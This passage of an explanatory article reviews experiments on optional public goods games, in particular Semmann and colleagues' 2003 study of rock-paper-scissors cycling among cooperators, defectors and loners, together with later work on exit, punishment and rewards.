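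*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) distinguishes two effects of letting players opt out, since punishers may want to leave as well as defectors. Punishers increase if defectors leave, because punishment then costs less, but defectors increase if punishers leave, because they then pay fewer fines. The model also includes competition between groups, so the long-run level of cooperation depends on the balance of all three.

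Experiments suggest that people can come to accept punishment voluntarily. In one cited by Hauert and colleagues, players could choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without. Most came to prefer the version with punishment, but usually only after a few rounds. This fits the idea that contributors feel safer where others can punish free riders, though choosing between two games is different from staying out altogether.

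In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) more directly tested the combination of exit with punishment or rewards, using a modified public goods game. Punishment alone increased cooperation more than rewards alone, but rewards had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary. They suggest that combining exit with rewards leads people to expect more from cooperating and better behaviour from others. Players in the evolutionary models have no such expectations and respond only to payoffs.

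## Do people playing the optional game cycle as predicted?

The models disagree about whether the optional game settles, cycles or loses a strategy because they assume different ways of learning. In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) had students play the game for money and found that the three strategies tended to replace one another in the predicted order. The evidence for this order is much stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of cycle, although later authors often cite the experiment as confirmation of the cycles.

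### Six players out of fourteen

The players were 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel, in 20 groups of 14. Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes the procedure. The students sat between partitions, started with 10 euros each and answered with silent switches. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six of the 14 to decide.

Each of the six students first chose whether to join. Those who stayed out earned 1.25 euros. The others then chose whether to pay 1.25 euros into the pool, without knowing how many had joined. The program multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. If only one student joined, that student earned 1.25 euros as a loner. In the model's terms, N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1, since the loner's payoff equals the contribution.

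At these values, contributing gains a player 1 euro in a pair and 25 cents in a group of three. It costs 13 cents in a group of four and 50 cents in a full group of six. So a player gains by contributing only when at least three of the six players stay out.

After each round, a screen showed the whole group what the six had chosen and earned. The students did not know how many rounds there would be. Because the theory predicts smoother cycles in larger populations, the researchers also told them that the program sometimes drew on strategies recorded from earlier players.

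In the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions. Six groups saw mostly loners (79 percent on average), eight saw mostly cooperators (61 percent) and six saw mostly defectors (64 percent). In the remaining 50 rounds, the screen showed the students' real choices. The invented decisions let the researchers test each of the three predicted responses directly.

### The response to a staged majority

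In round eight, the first with a real display, students who had seen mostly cooperators most often defected. Those who had seen mostly defectors most often stayed out, and those who had seen mostly loners most often cooperated. Semmann counted each group as one observation and found that this many correct predictions would be unlikely by chance (P < 0.004).

Two of these responses could come from copying the highest earner. If the screen showed four cooperators, one defector and one loner, the defector had earned 3.60 euros, each cooperator 2.35 and the loner 1.25. If it showed four defectors, one cooperator and one loner, the loner had earned the most, at 1.25 euros, while each defector had earned 0.90 and the cooperator had lost 0.35.

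The turn to cooperation is harder to explain this way. With four loners, one cooperator and one defector, the defector earned 2.25 euros, the loner 1.25 and the cooperator only 1.00, so anyone who copied the best-paid player would have defected. Students may instead have reasoned that few others would join and that contributing pays in a small group.

### The order of the leading strategies

In each of the next 50 rounds, the researchers identified the most common strategy among the six players. Whenever it changed from one round to the next, they recorded whether the change was in the predicted direction: from loners to cooperators, from cooperators to defectors, or from defectors to loners. Predicted changes were more common than unpredicted ones (P < 0.001 in a paired test across the 20 groups).

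Chance alone produces many changes of lead when only six people decide. If each student chose a given strategy with probability one third, its share in a single round would typically differ from one third by 19 percentage points. But if choices did not depend on earlier rounds, the lead would pass between any two strategies equally often in each direction on average, so predicted and unpredicted changes would be equally common. The test therefore gives good evidence that the groups tended to cycle in one direction.

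The result does not show how long the cycling lasted. The count covers all 50 rounds and gives changes soon after the staged start the same weight as later ones. A group that cycled for 20 rounds and then chose at random could still add to the result.

Semmann also lined up the groups to make the oscillations visible. For each group, he found the first round in which loners reached their highest share, then averaged the shares in that round and each of the next nine across all 20 groups. Cooperators became the most common after loners, followed by defectors and then loners again. He did the same for the peaks of cooperators and defectors.

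The initial peak in these curves comes partly from the method, because any fluctuating series falls on average after its highest point. But the method does not determine which strategy rises next, and in all three cases the predicted strategy did.

### Averages and payoffs

The model also predicts how common each strategy should be. With N = 6 and r = 3.6, the condition F(z) = 0 reduces to

10z⁴ + 7z³ + 4z² + z − 2 = 0

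once the solution z = 1 is divided out. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.424, so 42 percent of the population are loners at the rest point Q. Cooperators should make up σ/(r − 1) = 1/2.6, or 38 percent, of those who take part, a value that also holds as an average over any closed orbit. Loners average more than 42 percent on wide orbits, so Semmann gives that figure as a minimum.

| | Predicted | Observed |
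|---|---|---|
| Loners | at least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |

The observed shares are close to the predicted ones, but the differences are statistically significant for both loners (P = 0.003) and cooperators (P = 0.011). Wide oscillations would have raised the share of loners, so they cannot explain why it was lower than predicted. Semmann suggests that the students were less risk-averse than expected.

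Defectors earned significantly more than 1.25 euros, while cooperators' payoff did not differ significantly from that amount. Semmann attributes the extra income to defectors being rarer than predicted. They did make up a smaller share of participants, 57 percent instead of 62. But more students took part than at Q, so defectors were a slightly larger share of everyone who decided.

The payoffs are not a separate test of the theory, because they follow closely from the rules and the observed shares. When 43 percent of participants contribute, taking part earns about 1.41 euros on average. When 33 percent of the population are loners, defectors earn 14 cents more than cooperators according to the formula for F(z), which matches the observed gap. The payoffs do show that staying out was the least profitable choice on average, yet the students still stayed out in a third of their decisions.

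Random choices may be part of the explanation, because they pull all three shares towards a third. In rounds 21 to 35, the shares were 32 percent loners, 30 percent cooperators and 38 percent defectors, compared with 42, 22 and 35 percent at Q. The shares were almost the same in rounds 36 to 50.

Cooperation therefore persisted, whereas contributions in compulsory games usually decline. No group in the experiment played the compulsory game, so this comparison relies on other studies. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of cycling from that of smaller groups, since about four of the six students played in a typical round.

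### Too fast for imitation

The students reacted faster than the copying rule behind the replicator equation would allow. For the values in this experiment, a small oscillation around Q takes about 14.4 time units. One time unit would be one decision per student if students applied the rule after every decision and copied with a probability equal to the difference in average payoffs, measured in units of one contribution. Each student decides in only six of every 14 rounds, so a small oscillation would take about 34 rounds, and a wide one would take longer.

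In the averaged curves, however, the lead passed from loners through both other strategies and back within ten rounds. The students could see what the others had just done and respond immediately, as they had in round eight, so their behaviour was probably closer to choosing a best reply to recent play than to gradual imitation. Under best-reply dynamics, a large population usually spirals in to Q, so finding the predicted order in an experiment is not enough to support the closed orbits of the replicator equation.

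### Neutral orbits, limit cycles and noise

At least three kinds of motion would produce the observed order: neutral orbits, a stable limit cycle, and damped oscillations sustained by random choices.

Telling these apart would require starting groups at different distances from Q and tracking the size of their swings over many cycles. The experiment varied which strategy was most common at the start, but did not systematically vary the size of the initial disturbance. With six decisions per round, chance also hides much of the change in a group's swings. In a population of 14, chance would move even a neutral system from one orbit to another.

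The flat averages in the last 30 rounds are also inconclusive. The oscillations may have stopped, or the 20 groups may have kept cycling at different speeds, so that their highs and lows cancelled out in the average.

Longer experiments with rock-paper-scissors give better data on cycles. *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?* (2012) uses the version of the game whose rest point, like Q, is a center under the replicator equation. Six students played 300 rounds in random pairs, and each learned only their own result and their opponent's choice. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013), which uses the same design, reports persistent cycles with an average frequency of 0.029 per round. At that rate, a cycle takes about 34 rounds, so a 300-round session contains almost nine cycles, compared with about one and a half in 50 rounds.

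*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) explains persistent cycles in the game by conditional responses, in which a player's next choice depends on whether they just won, tied or lost. The cycles therefore need not come from imitation.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had groups of eight play in continuous time. Each player was matched with the whole group at every moment and saw a coloured map of the profits currently available. When players could change their strategies only slowly, the population went through distinct cycles, and the researchers could compare the size, frequency and direction of these cycles with the predictions of learning models. Running an optional public goods game in this format would give much better evidence about the kind of cycle than counting changes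 in the lead.

### Later experiments with optional participation

Most later experiments test whether the option to stay out increases cooperation, and many use rules under which the replicator equation predicts no lasting oscillation.

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, a review by Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), describes the experiment closest to the 2003 one. Ninety students at Wenzhou University played the optional game repeatedly in groups of five, with several values of r and σ. The researchers averaged each strategy's share over time, so their results cannot show whether the shares cycled.

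With r = 3, defectors were the most common at σ = 0.5 and loners at σ = 1.5. Szolnoki and colleagues call this increase in loners expected, but in the replicator equation a higher σ increases cooperation at the rest point and leaves the share of loners unchanged. The averages could still differ from the rest point if the groups were on wide orbits.

All three strategies also persisted where the theory predicts only one. With σ = 2.5 and r = 3, even a group made up entirely of cooperators earns less than loners, so everyone should stay out of the game. When r rises to 6, it exceeds the group size, so everyone should cooperate. Cooperators did become more common at r = 6, but the other strategies remained. Szolnoki and colleagues suggest that bounded rationality and emotions allowed all three to persist.

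In *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, Boun My and Chalvignac had 135 students play 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. They kept the return on each contributed token at 0.75 regardless of how many took part, so contributing did not become profitable in smaller groups. This removed the mechanism behind the cycles in the optional game.

A related pattern did appear in a third of the groups with the higher exit payoff. Some of the larger contributors left, and the remaining players either left too or contributed more. Those who had left then came back. Leaving seems to have worked as a threat, and contributions recovered instead of declining steadily. But the recovery happened only once rather than repeating in a cycle, and players chose to stay out in only 16 percent of cases.

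Boun My and Chalvignac also describe a 1999 experiment by Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser that did produce a lasting cycle. Players could move between groups but could not stay out altogether. High contributors kept escaping to smaller groups, and free riders kept following them. The cycle in the optional game depends instead on players choosing whether to take part.

In Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment, 144 people played in groups of six that changed every period. Each contribution cost 10 units and gave the other members 20 units in total. Contributors got nothing back from their own payment, so the replicator equation predicts no closed orbits. The main treatments also lasted only ten periods.

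In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) separately tested two ways voluntary participation might increase cooperation. Pairs of players met only once. In one version, they decided whether to join before contributing. In the other, they could withdraw after seeing what their partner had contributed. If either player stayed out or withdrew, both received a fixed payoff. The option to join had no effect on cooperation, but the threat of withdrawal increased it strongly. Hauert and colleagues' optional game has no such threat, because loners decide before they know what the others will do.

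Work on the prisoner's dilemma also distinguishes leaving a partner from taking a loner's payoff. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* studies repeated games in which players leave partners who defect, and finds that cooperators and defectors can coexist without cycling. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) adds agreements that players can accept before the game. In this theoretical model, the option to exit makes players more willing to accept an agreement, but many then abandon the game instead of cooperating.

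Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, compared optional and compulsory games among 236 people in Italy. Groups of four shared a pool of doubled contributions, and staying out paid the same as being in a group where nobody contributed. The model predicts no lasting oscillation under these conditions (r = 2 and σ = 0), and people played each version only once. Without punishment, the option to stay out made no significant difference to contributions, and only 12 of the 176 people who could stay out did so.

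Pancotto and colleagues' results bear more directly on the dispute over punishment by loners. They let people who stayed out punish the others, and found that these loners rarely punished high contributors. Most punishment of high contributors came from participants who contributed little. This supports the assumption that loners do not punish cooperators, at least in a single anonymous game. But contributions were highest when participation was compulsory and players could punish, so the experiment does not support the idea that being free to stay out makes punishment more effective.
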